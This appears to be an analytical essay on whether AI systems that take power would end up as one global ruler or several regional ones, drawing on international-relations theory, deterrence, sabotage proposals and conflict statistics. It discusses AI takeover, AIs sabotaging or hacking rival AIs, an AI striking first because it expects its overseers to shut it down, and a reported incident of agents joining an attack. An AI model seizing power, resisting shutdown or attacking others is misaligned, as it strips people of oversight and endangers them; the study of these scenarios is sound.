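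The case for a single ruler then no longer requires one region to be far ahead when AIs take power, only that large breakthroughs keep happening. If each breakthrough had a 10% chance of giving somebody a decisive advantage, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, rising to 88% after twenty.

The result is very different if the chance falls with each breakthrough, perhaps because less remains to be discovered or because the rivals learn to watch each other. If it started at 10% and halved each time, the total chance of a single ruler emerging would never rise above about 19%. So a long future does not by itself make a single ruler likely. The argument also assumes that the single ruler lasts. But a later breakthrough could help a rebel region as much as an earlier one had helped the ruler.

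### Wendt's route to a world state

Wendt also thinks anarchy leads to a single authority, but his argument that a world state is inevitable relies much less on conquest. He describes two pressures that work together. Weapons become more destructive, so states find it harder to protect their people alone. Individuals and groups also want to be recognised as equals, and will struggle against any order in which they are not.

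Wendt expects the world to pass through five stages. It begins as a system of states with no shared rules. States then form a society by recognising each other's sovereignty, but can still fight limited wars. Next they agree to settle disputes without violence, and then to defend each other against any aggressor. The last stage is a world state with a monopoly on legitimate force. Wendt thinks each earlier stage is unstable because it leaves some people without full recognition or reliable protection. An empire that ruled by fear would also be unstable, because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition.

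Shannon objected that people can choose otherwise. Wendt accepts that choices can affect the speed and the route, but he still thinks the outcome is fixed. Another difficulty is that the world won't necessarily reach an arrangement just because it would be stable. A ball will stay at the bottom of a valley, but it may also stay in a hollow halfway up the hill. Similarly, states that recognised each other as equals and could all retaliate against an attack might stay separate.

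The argument is even weaker if the rulers are AIs that answer to nobody. They may not want recognition, which leaves only the pressure from more destructive weapons, and that pressure might make them keep their distance from each other instead of uniting. Their human subjects could still want recognition, but they might have no say in whether the regions merged. If regional AIs did fight until one was left, the result would probably be closer to the empire that Wendt expects to fail than to the world state he considers inevitable.

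### State systems on a computer

In *Machiavelli in Machina* (1977), the political scientists Bremer and Mihalka simulated a world of roughly a hundred hexagonal states that followed the logic of power politics. Each state estimated its neighbours' strength, sometimes wrongly, and considered who might help whom. It attacked if it expected to win, and the winner took territory and resources from the loser. Under these rules, a few states tended to absorb the rest, and one could come to dominate the map.

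*Exploring Realpolitik* (Cusack and Stoll, 1990) extended this design by varying, among other things, how states decided whether to fight and how much they lost by fighting. Depending on these settings, some simulated worlds became one empire, while others still had several states at the end of the run.

Cederman (1997), in *Emergent Actors in World Politics*, built a model in which some states were "predators" that attacked when they had enough of an advantage, and others were "prey" that only defended themselves. He found that strong defences and defensive alliances could make domination by one power more likely, instead of preserving a world of many states. This is because few predators manage to grow when conquest is difficult, so the first to break through may meet no rival of its own size. Easier conquest can let several predators grow at once and then hold each other back.

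These results give reason to doubt that strong defences alone would keep regional AIs independent. They do not show how likely a single ruler is in reality, because the share of runs that end in one empire depends on the rules and settings the researchers chose. Four large regions also differ from a hundred small states, because there may be no weak neighbours for a predator to absorb. However, the assumption that a winner can add the loser's resources to its own may fit AIs better than it fitted human conquerors.

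A run that stops when one state owns the whole map also cannot show how long its empire would have lasted.

### What happens if rulers can split again

A small model shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are four regional AIs, and that each pair merges at an average rate *m*, whether by conquest or by agreement. Four rulers make six pairs, so the first merger takes 1/(6*m*) on average. The remaining three rulers make three pairs and take another 1/(3*m*), and the last two take 1/*m*. The expected time until one ruler is left is therefore

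1/(6*m*) + 1/(3*m*) + 1/*m* = 1.5/*m*.

If each pair merges at a rate of once a century, reaching a single ruler takes 150 years, and the world has just two rulers for 100 of them. As long as mergers never reverse, a single ruler would eventually be certain even at a rate of once in ten thousand years.

Now suppose that each ruler can also split in two, at a rate *s*, but that there are never more than four. In the long run, the share of time that the world spends under one ruler is

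1 / (1 + *r* + 2*r*²/3 + *r*³/3), where *r* = *s*/*m*.

If rulers split at the same rate as pairs merge, *r* is 1 and the world is united only a third of the time. The table gives the results for other splitting rates, with each pair still merging at a rate of once a century.

| Rate at which each ruler splits | Share of time under one ruler | Average length of a united period |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 90% | 1,000 years |
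| Once in 200 years | 59% | 200 years |
| Once in 100 years | 33% | 100 years |
| Once in 50 years | 12% | 50 years |

Splitting also changes how much harm unification does. Without splits, the world goes through only three mergers in total. If rulers split once a century, there are about 1.7 mergers and as many splits per century for as long as the process continues. If most of these were wars, the harm of unification would keep recurring, and a single ruler that kept breaking up could cause more conflict than regional rulers that never tried to unite.

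The model leaves out much. Real rulers might ally against the largest, which would slow the last merger, or a large ruler might absorb small ones faster as it grew. But the conclusion that unity has to be durable does not depend on the exact rates. *Paths to singleton* assumes this durability, on the grounds that a singleton would have the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent.

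AI rulers may split less often than human empires. An emperor has to trust governors who collect their own taxes, command their own troops and may want to be emperors themselves. A global AI could govern distant provinces through copies that share its goals and report to it within seconds. It would also have no foreign rival to arm its rebels, whereas Mearsheimer would expect regional powers to arm each other's. The lack of a rival could matter a lot by itself. If rulers in a divided world still split once a century, but a sole ruler did so only once in a thousand years, the world would be united 83% of the time.

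The copies would have to keep the same goals, though. If each copy gradually changed as it learned from local experience, the provinces might end up with rulers that had different goals and already had the means to run their regions. A global AI could reduce that risk by updating every copy from the centre and controlling the weapons itself, but then a province could not change its own software or command its own defences, and would be helpless if the centre failed.

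## The case that regional AIs would last

Regional AI authorities might stay separate for a long time even if each wanted to rule the world. If one started to become stronger than the rest, all the others would have a reason to stop it. Kenneth Waltz thought this tends to keep any one state from taking over.

### Why rivals combine against the strongest

Waltz's theory, like Mearsheimer's, starts from anarchy and the wish to survive. But as Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz thinks a state should want to be only somewhat stronger than its potential rivals, not as strong as possible. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) warns that weakness may tempt others to attack a state, but that great strength may frighten them into arming and joining forces against it.

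Suppose four regional AIs hold 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the world's power. If the largest conquers the smallest, it will have 55%, more than the other two combined. Those two therefore have a reason to help defend the smallest now, while the three of them still hold 60%. They don't need to like the smallest AI or share its aims, and either might have been willing to take its region. Because this kind of balancing requires no goodwill, it is easier to imagine among AIs than Kant's peace between republics.

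Waltz thought that two great powers were safer than several. With only two, each knows where the danger comes from and can meet it mostly with its own forces, so losing an ally matters little. With more, each has to guess who will side with whom. Two rulers can split into opposing camps in only one way, but four can do so in 7 ways and six in 31. However, a world of two has no third power to help the weaker side. If one of two regional AIs pulled ahead, the other could only try to build faster, so conquest may be more likely with two rulers than with several, even if miscalculation is less likely.

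### Why balancing can fail

States do not always balance against a would-be conqueror, partly because stopping one is a public good, like economic stability in Kindleberger's account. Suppose a region loses 3 units by sending weapons to a coalition, and the weapons lower the leader's chance of conquering everyone by 10 percentage points. If each of four threatened regions would lose 20 units if conquered, sending the weapons reduces the sender's expected loss by only 2 units, so it keeps them, even though sending them would reduce the four regions' combined expected loss by 8. If each region would lose 40 units, sending the weapons reduces the sender's expected loss by 4, so it sends them. A leader could therefore weaken a coalition by promising to treat conquered regions gently, if the other regions believed the promise.

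Alliances can also fail by being too tight. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, point out that Waltz's theory allows for two mistakes when there are several great powers. States may "chain-gang", binding themselves so closely to an ally that they follow it into a reckless war, or "pass the buck", leaving others to face the threat. The choice depends partly on whether they think attackers or defenders have the advantage, since a state can wait if defence is strong but cannot risk losing its ally if attackers can win quickly. Richey, in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, uses this reasoning to predict that American allies in the region are more likely to pass the buck than to chain-gang, because defence has the advantage there.

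Chain-ganging is the more disputed of the two. The usual example is the First World War, but *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) draws on research into how allies restrain each other to reject both that example and the theory's logic. If the paper is right, regional AIs could form alliances with less fear that one member would drag the rest into war.

Some states join the stronger side instead. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) argues that they often do so to share in the gains, not only out of fear. In the four-region example, the leader needs only one partner to outweigh the rest, because even the smallest region would bring its side to 55%. The partner might expect to be conquered next, but it could still join if it valued the immediate gain enough or thought another region would join first.

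Mearsheimer concludes that Waltz's theory explains how the world should work better than how it has worked. That is a serious weakness in a theory of human states, but perhaps a smaller one in a theory of AI rulers, which might follow their long-term interests more consistently than human leaders have. However, better strategists would also be better at leaving others to confront a powerful rival, so it is unclear whether AI rulers would balance against such rivals more often than human states have.

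### Millidge's coalition of AIs

In an essay from January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge applies a similar argument to AIs. He calls a future with one ruling AI "monotheism" and a future with many "polytheism". Regional AI authorities would be a type of polytheism he calls an oligopoly, in which a few AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. He asks what would have to happen for one of them to win outright.

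First, the leading AI's capability would have to double several times before its rivals caught up. When Millidge wrote, training a successor model took about three to six months, so an AI with a six-month lead that had to retrain each time would complete only one or two rounds of improvement. He contrasts this with older predictions that an AI might improve itself within hours or even seconds, which assumed that it would think at the speed of a computer processor. Current models produce at most a few thousand words or parts of words per second.

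The returns on self-improvement would also have to stay high. Millidge thinks they probably diminish, because developers have had to double training resources for each further, equal reduction in a model's errors. New chips and power stations also take months or years to build. But he is unsure, since an AI might learn new skills without retraining, or quickly improve the software around the model.

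Finally, the leader would have to turn its intelligence into a decisive strategic advantage before the others caught up. The fastest way might be to break into rivals' computers and delete their models or plant hard-to-find errors. Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage in computer security but suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Winning elections or cornering the market for chips would probably be too slow if rivals were only months behind.

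In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) adds that rivals only need to be able to resist, which usually takes less time than learning to dominate. A breakthrough also takes time to become a weapon. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. The leader might also not know about any rivals that had developed in secret.

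An AI that failed to win quickly might still win over time, because more resources allow faster growth and even a small early lead could compound until nobody could resist. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a larger empire has more cities, research and soldiers, and so conquers more land. Designers add penalties for large empires, such as higher maintenance costs and unhappy citizens, because otherwise a player who gets ahead of the computer opponents almost always wins.

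In games between several people, players expand until they run into each other, and early wars may eliminate a few. The rest then form alliances against whoever is strongest or most aggressive. The leader could beat any one of them but not all of them at once. In Millidge's experience, the alliances usually settle into two blocs of almost equal strength. He thinks AIs that emerged at about the same time could reach a similar balance, which might last indefinitely.

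Millidge admits that coalitions form more easily in games than they did in history, because players can talk instantly and mostly play to win. Regional AIs could probably communicate just as quickly. But players in these games usually start roughly equal, while regional AIs might not. The games are also zero-sum, so one side can gain only what another loses, and Millidge notes that real AIs might instead agree to share resources in proportion to their power.

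Even if the analogy is good, it does not suggest that regional rule would be peaceful, because Millidge's two blocs spend the rest of the game "in eternal war with one another". His argument supports the idea that no single AI would win, but it gives no reason to expect the blocs to stop fighting.

Millidge also describes a paradox for people trying to make AI safe. Better computer security would help protect them from a hostile AI, but it would also protect hostile AIs from a friendly one, making a world of many AIs more likely. Racing also makes that world more likely, because a project that cannot win can still shorten the winner's lead. This gives anyone who thinks a single ruler would be bad a reason to race.

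Expansion into space could give one AI another chance to become dominant. Millidge expects defenders to have the advantage over interstellar distances, so whoever settled a distant region first could probably keep it. An AI that controlled most of the sun's energy might stop its rivals from launching spacecraft and claim nearly everything beyond the solar system, even if those rivals survived on Earth. It might have to keep blocking their launches for thousands or even millions of years.

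### How long a coalition has

How much time the others have depends on the leader's share of world power and on how much faster it grows. If the leader starts with a share *s*, and its yearly growth rate is higher than everyone else's by *g*, it matches all the others together after

ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / *g* years,

where ln is the natural logarithm and growth compounds continuously. A leader with 30% of world power faces rivals with 70%. If it grows 5 percentage points a year faster than they do, it matches them in about 17 years, but at 20 points it takes only about 4.

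| Leader's share at the start | 5 points a year faster | 20 points a year faster | 100 points a year faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 years | 11 years | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 28 years | 6.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 30% | 17 years | 4.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 40% | 8.1 years | 2.0 years | 0.4 years |

Seventeen years is plenty of time for the others to notice what is happening and form an alliance. Ten months might be enough for AIs that can negotiate in seconds, but not if they also have to build factories and weapons.

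The table assumes that every rival joins the coalition and that the allies fight as well together as one ruler would. If only half of the rivals' strength joined, the coalition would have 35% against the leader's 30%. A leader growing 5 points faster would match the coalition in about three years instead of 17, and one growing 20 points faster would need only about nine months. If less than 43% of the rivals' strength joined, the coalition would be weaker than the leader from the start. Free riding can therefore take away most of the time the coalition has to act, even when most of the world opposes the leader.

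Diminishing returns could stop a leader from overtaking the others combined. Suppose the leader starts with a 30% share and grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the rest, but this advantage halves every ten years. Its share would level off at about 47%. To reach a majority, the leader would have to sustain its growth advantage for longer, so Millidge's doubts about returns matter as much as the size of the early lead.

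The coalition may also be tempted to attack early. If its members expect the leader to keep gaining, they do best to fight, or at least threaten to, while they are still ahead. Regional rule could then survive through repeated wars against whichever AI was growing fastest. Those wars count toward the yearly harm of having several rulers, even if each one prevents a conquest.

### What distance and defence add

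A region does not need to be as strong as its attacker if the attacker loses strength on the way. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient: a state is strongest at home, and the force it can apply falls with distance. In a simple version, a defender with home strength *B* is safe from an attacker with home strength *A* if

*B* > *A* − *c* × *d*,

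where *d* is the distance between them and *c* is the strength that the attacker loses per unit of distance. If *A* is 100, *B* is 70 and the attacker loses 10 points for every thousand kilometres, it arrives with only 60 after four thousand kilometres and should lose. If better transport halves the loss, it arrives with 80 and should win.

Distance would weaken an attack by robots much more than an attack on computer networks. It also weakens the defender's allies. A coalition might outnumber the leader but have most of its strength across an ocean from the fighting.

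Strong defences give regions more time. A leader that starts with 30% of total strength and grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the opposing coalition would match it in about 17 years. If defences meant the leader needed twice the coalition's strength to win, it would have to wait about 31 years. If it grew 20 points faster, the wait would rise from four years to nearly eight. But by Christensen and Snyder's reasoning, the same defences could make each region more willing to leave the fighting to others. Defences would therefore protect regions best where each could hold out alone.

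### Whether nuclear retaliation would still work

Nuclear weapons could let a region hold out alone even against a much stronger attacker. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, explains in an interview that deterrence means convincing an adversary that an attack would fail or bring the attacker more harm than gain. It depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how this worked in the Cold War, when whichever superpower attacked first could expect the other to destroy it.

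In their interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that AI could give a country only limited dominance as long as its rivals kept a secure second strike. Fearon agrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's weapons in one attack, or build a perfect defence against those that survived. Either task would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon is more worried that AGI would help individuals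 and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within.

Finding nearly all of a rival's weapons is not enough to disarm it. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and these chances are independent, it has about a 10% chance of missing at least one. With a hundred mobile launchers at the same odds, that rises to 63%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because an attacker that cut every launcher off from its orders at once would not have to find them one by one. This is why disconnected systems matter.

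*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. If *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* the harm from its retaliation and *I* the cost of the strike, the prize has to be worth at least

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 1, the prize would have to be worth about 107 to justify attacking the ten submarines, and about 1,735 to justify attacking the hundred launchers. But an attacker that was 99.9% sure of disarming its enemy would need a prize worth only 2. Fearon's point about testing matters here, because an attacker that could never rehearse the strike would find it hard to be so sure.

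The same paper argues that the race to AGI lacks this protection, because the winner will dominate the loser in every domain and leave it no credible second strike. This argument depends on an assumption that Fearon denies.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could help find hidden warheads and control autonomous weapons that disable command centres and missiles very quickly. AI could also make major wars more likely by influencing military decisions. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would only give a state time to build more resilient ones, and that a state without an AI industry comparable to its rival's would eventually lose the contest. If so, regions with similar AIs could protect themselves for a long time, while weaker regions might slowly lose their independence.

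Even if Fearon is right about the technology, rulers might not believe him. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear-armed states to use AI in more dangerous ways when they are less confident in their second strike, for example by letting AI speed up escalation. Regional AIs that were confident in their second strike might therefore be less likely to escalate than ones that had to react within seconds.

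Retaliation also has to threaten something the attacker values. A regional AI that cared about its people would fear losing its cities. One that cared only about its own survival might accept that loss if it had copies in bunkers, so its rivals would have to threaten the bunkers and the power supply. Deterrence must also keep working year after year, because even if the chance of nuclear war were only 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 39%.

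### Deterrence by sabotage

Regions could also try to prevent any one of them from gaining a dangerous lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the first state to succeed might dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They might secretly interfere with the training of a model or, if that failed, physically damage its data centres. If every state knew that its rivals would do this, none would try to get far ahead. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) present the plan as a way to turn an existing impulse towards sabotage into stable deterrence.

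Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND. One of the three says in a later paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China has the means to carry out the necessary attack without nuclear weapons. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

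Rivals would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the deterrence plan assumes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares detecting such progress with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test, when American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Software leaves no such residue, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's success surprised many observers, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik had in 1957.

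Mistakes could be common even if regions had good spies. Suppose that one in fifty projects is dangerous, and that a region's spies raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. About 84% of alarms would then be false. A region that attacked after every alarm would mostly destroy harmless projects, and each attack could start a war. *The Jackpot Jinx* objects more generally that the plan does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no side can do better by changing its strategy alone. It predicts miscalculation instead of stability.

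Regional AIs might monitor each other more closely than human governments do, perhaps by letting each other inspect their systems, but they could also be better at hiding their work. Sabotage is a form of conflict, so if the regions stayed separate by often carrying out threats of sabotage, they would still be fighting.

### How close the leading powers are now

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes AI today as bipolar, dominated by the United States and China. In 2024, the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. The gap in computing power was wider. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had about 15%.

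By that second measure, all other countries together had only a third as much computing power as the United States, so a coalition against it would already be too late. Yet the United States does not rule the world, because computing power does not translate directly into the ability to conquer and several of its rivals have nuclear weapons. The percentages are more useful as a warning that the leader in an AI struggle might start with far more than the 30% in the earlier example.

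These countries may also not be single powers. Private companies, including Anthropic, build the leading American models. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk while still using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In China, Segal thinks, the Communist Party is clearly in charge. Wendt's test is whether those who control force can act independently. By that test, most American computing power might not belong to one power unless the government took charge of the companies.

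We can't tell from these figures how large a later lead would be. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope to gain an advantage in chips, energy or talent, or by using AI more widely in their economies. Segal thinks they might never catch up if the best models keep needing enormous amounts of money and electricity, and if those models then learn to improve themselves. Today's competitors also draw on many of the same researchers. China trains close to half of the world's top researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Regional AIs might close their borders to people and ideas, and do most of the research themselves. A region with 15% of the world's computing power would then struggle to keep up with one that had 75%, although it might need much less computing power to keep a few missiles hidden.

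## The case that one ruler moves the conflict inside

A region that is falling behind might attack a stronger one while it still has a chance, rather than wait to be taken over. If the stronger region wins anyway, its new subjects may keep resisting, and its own people and machines may fight over who commands it. On this view, a global AI would come to power through a war between regions and then face wars inside its borders.

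### War over who becomes the ruler

Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars before when they feared a rival would gain a decisive lead. *The Manhattan Trap* explains how a race to superintelligence could cause another preventive war. Such a race makes sense only if the winner could overcome everyone else's forces, including their nuclear weapons. But then the others have strong reason to stop anyone from finishing. They might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. The paper cites a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

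According to the paper, a leader could avoid this in three ways, but none is promising. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, though in that case there would be no race to win. The leader might keep its project secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, which would require a contest so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Security tight enough to stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the leader's work would also give them more reason to attack.

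Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would go this far, at least for now. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves very quickly. Rulers would have much less reason to attack if they believed Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive.

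Some of these doubts would be weaker if the rulers were already AIs. An AI that governs a region would probably take powerful AI seriously and see a neighbour's new data centre as a possible threat. The danger of nuclear retaliation would remain. A declining ruler prefers war now if it expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting, and an AI might judge this without the wishful thinking that sometimes persuades governments to wait.

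A single ruler could also come to power by agreement. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats consent and conquest as separate routes to a world government but expects a mixture of the two, because it is much easier to imagine nearly every country joining than all of them. The holdouts might then face all the other countries combined. Unless the holdouts had nuclear weapons, they would probably lose quickly, so the war might be small.

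### Kant and Waltz on world government

Kant thought that a world under one ruler would not stay peaceful. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he granted that separate states live in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them, but he preferred this to one power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows. A universal monarchy would therefore become a "soulless despotism", destroy whatever was good in its subjects, and then collapse into anarchy. He also thought that differences of language and religion kept peoples apart. He recommended a league of free states with no power to coerce its members.

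His first argument, about distance, may not apply to an AI that could govern every province through a copy of itself. His point about language and religion is harder to answer, because it concerns the subjects rather than the ruler. An AI could speak every language and still be unable to satisfy two communities that each want their own religious law to govern the same city.

Waltz (1979), in *Theory of International Politics*, worried more about who would control a world government. States will not hand over their defence to a central agency unless it can protect them from each other, so the more dangerous they are, the stronger it has to be. But a stronger agency is also more worth controlling, which gives states more reason to fight over it. Waltz concluded that the prospect of world government would be an invitation to prepare for "world civil war".

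A standard economic model of contests makes the same point. Suppose *n* equal contenders compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. When each does the best it can against the others, their combined effort is

*V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*.

In the model, if four regions compete for control of a global AI worth 100 units to whoever directs it, they together put in effort worth 75. If the central government could decide only a tenth as much, they would put in 7.5. The effort might go into lobbying or elections instead of weapons, so this result doesn't imply war. But a global AI with final authority over everything would be the largest prize anyone has ever competed for. The model also applies only if somebody can direct the AI. If nobody can, the contest has to happen earlier, over the goals its makers give it.

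### How much conflict is already inside states

Most armed conflicts today are internal. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research project at Uppsala University in Sweden, recorded 65 active conflicts involving at least one government in 2025. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that only eight were between states, although that was the most since records began in 1946. The other 57, almost nine in ten, were inside states, some with foreign troops taking part.

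Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, gives about 153,000 battle deaths in the 65 conflicts. Russia's war with Ukraine accounts for at least 94,700 of them, or 62%, according to the news site Lebanon24. UCDP also counts "one-sided violence", in which a government or armed group kills civilians, and fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, gives the totals for both.

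| Kind of violence in 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| War between Russia and Ukraine | at least 94,700 |
| Other conflicts involving a state | about 58,000 |
| One-sided violence against civilians | about 76,500 |
| Conflicts between non-state groups | about 14,500 |

One war between states therefore caused most of the year's battle deaths and about 39% of all deaths from organised violence. Most of the remaining 61% happened inside states, unless the other seven interstate conflicts were much deadlier than they appear.

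Border disputes and other quarrels that lead to wars between states could continue between the provinces of a global AI. But remarks by Therése Pettersson of UCDP, reported by Lebanon24, give some support to the case for one ruler. She links the growing violence between states partly to a world with more centres of power, in which the United States is less clearly the world's policeman. She adds that the trend is too old to blame on one American administration.

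The figures also do not show that having one government leads to civil war. Rustad finds that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, so most states had none. A government that most people accept, or that is too strong to challenge, can keep the peace at home for a long time. The question is whether a global AI would resemble those governments or collapsing ones.

Sudan is an example of the second kind. Its civil war broke out in 2023 without a foreign invasion, when the army and a paramilitary force that had served the same government stopped obeying the same commander and began fighting each other. In 2025, UCDP recorded more than 60,000 civilian deaths in the city of El Fasher alone, most of them in massacres after the paramilitaries captured it.

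### Would an AI ruler escape the causes of civil war?

Subjects could still revolt against an AI. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* gives one reason they might have less cause to. A superintelligence that ruled alone could take a share of what people produce every year. This would give it an "encompassing interest" in their output, so it would behave like a rational autocrat and not destroy them. If rival superintelligences existed, people could flee from a greedy one, and competition would limit how much each could take.

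Suppose output falls in proportion to the tax rate, so that a ruler taking a share *t* of what people produce collects *t*(1 − *t*) of what they would produce untaxed. A ruler whose subjects cannot leave collects the most by taking half. If they could move to a region that took 20%, the ruler would have to take about the same or lose them. Being able to leave also gives unhappy people an alternative to rebellion, which they would not have under a global ruler. The argument fails altogether if machines do nearly all the work, because the ruler would then lose little by neglecting the people or taking the land they live on.

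A global ruler could also face secession, since a region may want to leave even if it doesn't want to govern anyone else. Rebels usually have less experience of governing than the ruler they oppose, but rebels who seized a working copy of a global AI and could change its instructions would have an equally capable ruler. They would still be short of computers and weapons, and the centre could reduce the danger by making its copies stop working without regular permission to run.

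Such movements are also hard to foresee. Assadi notes that someone asking in AD 600 who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam. He uses this example to argue that a new ideology might create a world government, but one could also break up a world government just as unexpectedly.

A fight over who controls the system is perhaps the most likely cause of internal conflict. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as foreign ones, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. A coup might be over in hours and kill few people, but if two factions each controlled part of the system, the result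 could look more like Sudan's civil war.

The AI could also be a party to the conflict. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma between people and an AI that is not yet powerful enough to be safe from them. People fear that the AI will gain power over them, and the AI expects that they may shut it down. Each side might gain by striking first, even if both would rather cooperate. This danger would be greatest while the AI was taking power, and again whenever its overseers tried to replace it with a new version.

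### Copies that disagree and copies that fail together

If a global AI is made of many copies, they might also stop acting as one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that some but not all of the agents in one incident had joined a common attack. Agents that decline to join an attack are not yet a rival government, but a ruler whose copies can make different decisions about using force would fail Wendt's test for being one ruler.

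Assadi suggests that if an AI's goals drift, it may be possible to reset it to an earlier state, a remedy no human government has. This works well when everyone agrees which copy has changed. But if the copies in two provinces each have evidence that the other has drifted, each may try to reset the other, and both would believe they were restoring the lawful government. In human civil wars, too, each side often claims to defend the true king or constitution.

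Keeping all the copies identical would prevent such disputes, but one fault could then affect every copy. Suppose a global AI runs 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy fails each year, but typically only one or two do, and hundreds of healthy copies can contain them. If the copies are identical and always fail together, the chance of any failure is only 0.1% a year, but no healthy copy would be left to contain it. Both cases average one failed copy a year. Over a century, the identical copies would have about a 10% chance of all failing at once.

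If the ruler's copies stopped working, food deliveries, policing and hospitals might stop too, and people with no government of their own would have to improvise one, perhaps while competing for the ruler's idle weapons. If the copies kept running with a harmful goal, there would be no outside power to fight them. Regional AIs built on different designs would be less likely to fail together, though they could still share a fault if they had all copied the same software.

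### Tyranny and stagnation

Some critics worry more that a world government would last than that it would collapse. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended because they lost wars, or because the leader died and his successors no longer believed in the system. People under these regimes could also see from freer and richer countries that they could live differently. A world government would have no foreign armies to fear and no better-run neighbours. Caplan thought technology might also solve the succession problem, for example by extending a dictator's life.

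Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall and 25% if it fell to one. He presented these numbers as guesses. Much of the gap between the last two follows by definition, since a world government cannot exist while there are many independent countries. The 25% is more informative, because it means even Caplan thought a single government would probably not become a lasting tyranny.

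An AI ruler might raise that estimate. It need not age or die, which would remove one of the two ways Caplan thought tyrannies end. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI's original goals were good, or whether somebody could still change them.

Hanson's *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018) makes a related argument. It points out that someone who could fall into a suicidal mood in any month has to avoid one for a thousand months in a row to live to 83. A world government would have to avoid fatal decisions for far longer. To have an even chance of lasting just a thousand months, it would have to keep its risk below about 0.07% a month. When one country among many makes a terrible decision, the others usually survive, but this comparison assumes that no country can destroy the rest. If each of several regional AIs could start a war that killed everyone, dividing the world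 would increase the number of rulers who could make a fatal decision.

Hanson also worries that a world government would decay. Old organisations, like old software, tend to accumulate rules and habits that no longer work and are hard to remove. Rivals normally replace organisations that decay, but a world government would have no rivals. An AI ruler could in principle rewrite its rules from scratch, which no old bureaucracy has managed to do, but with no other governments to compare itself with, it would need another way to notice that the rules were failing.

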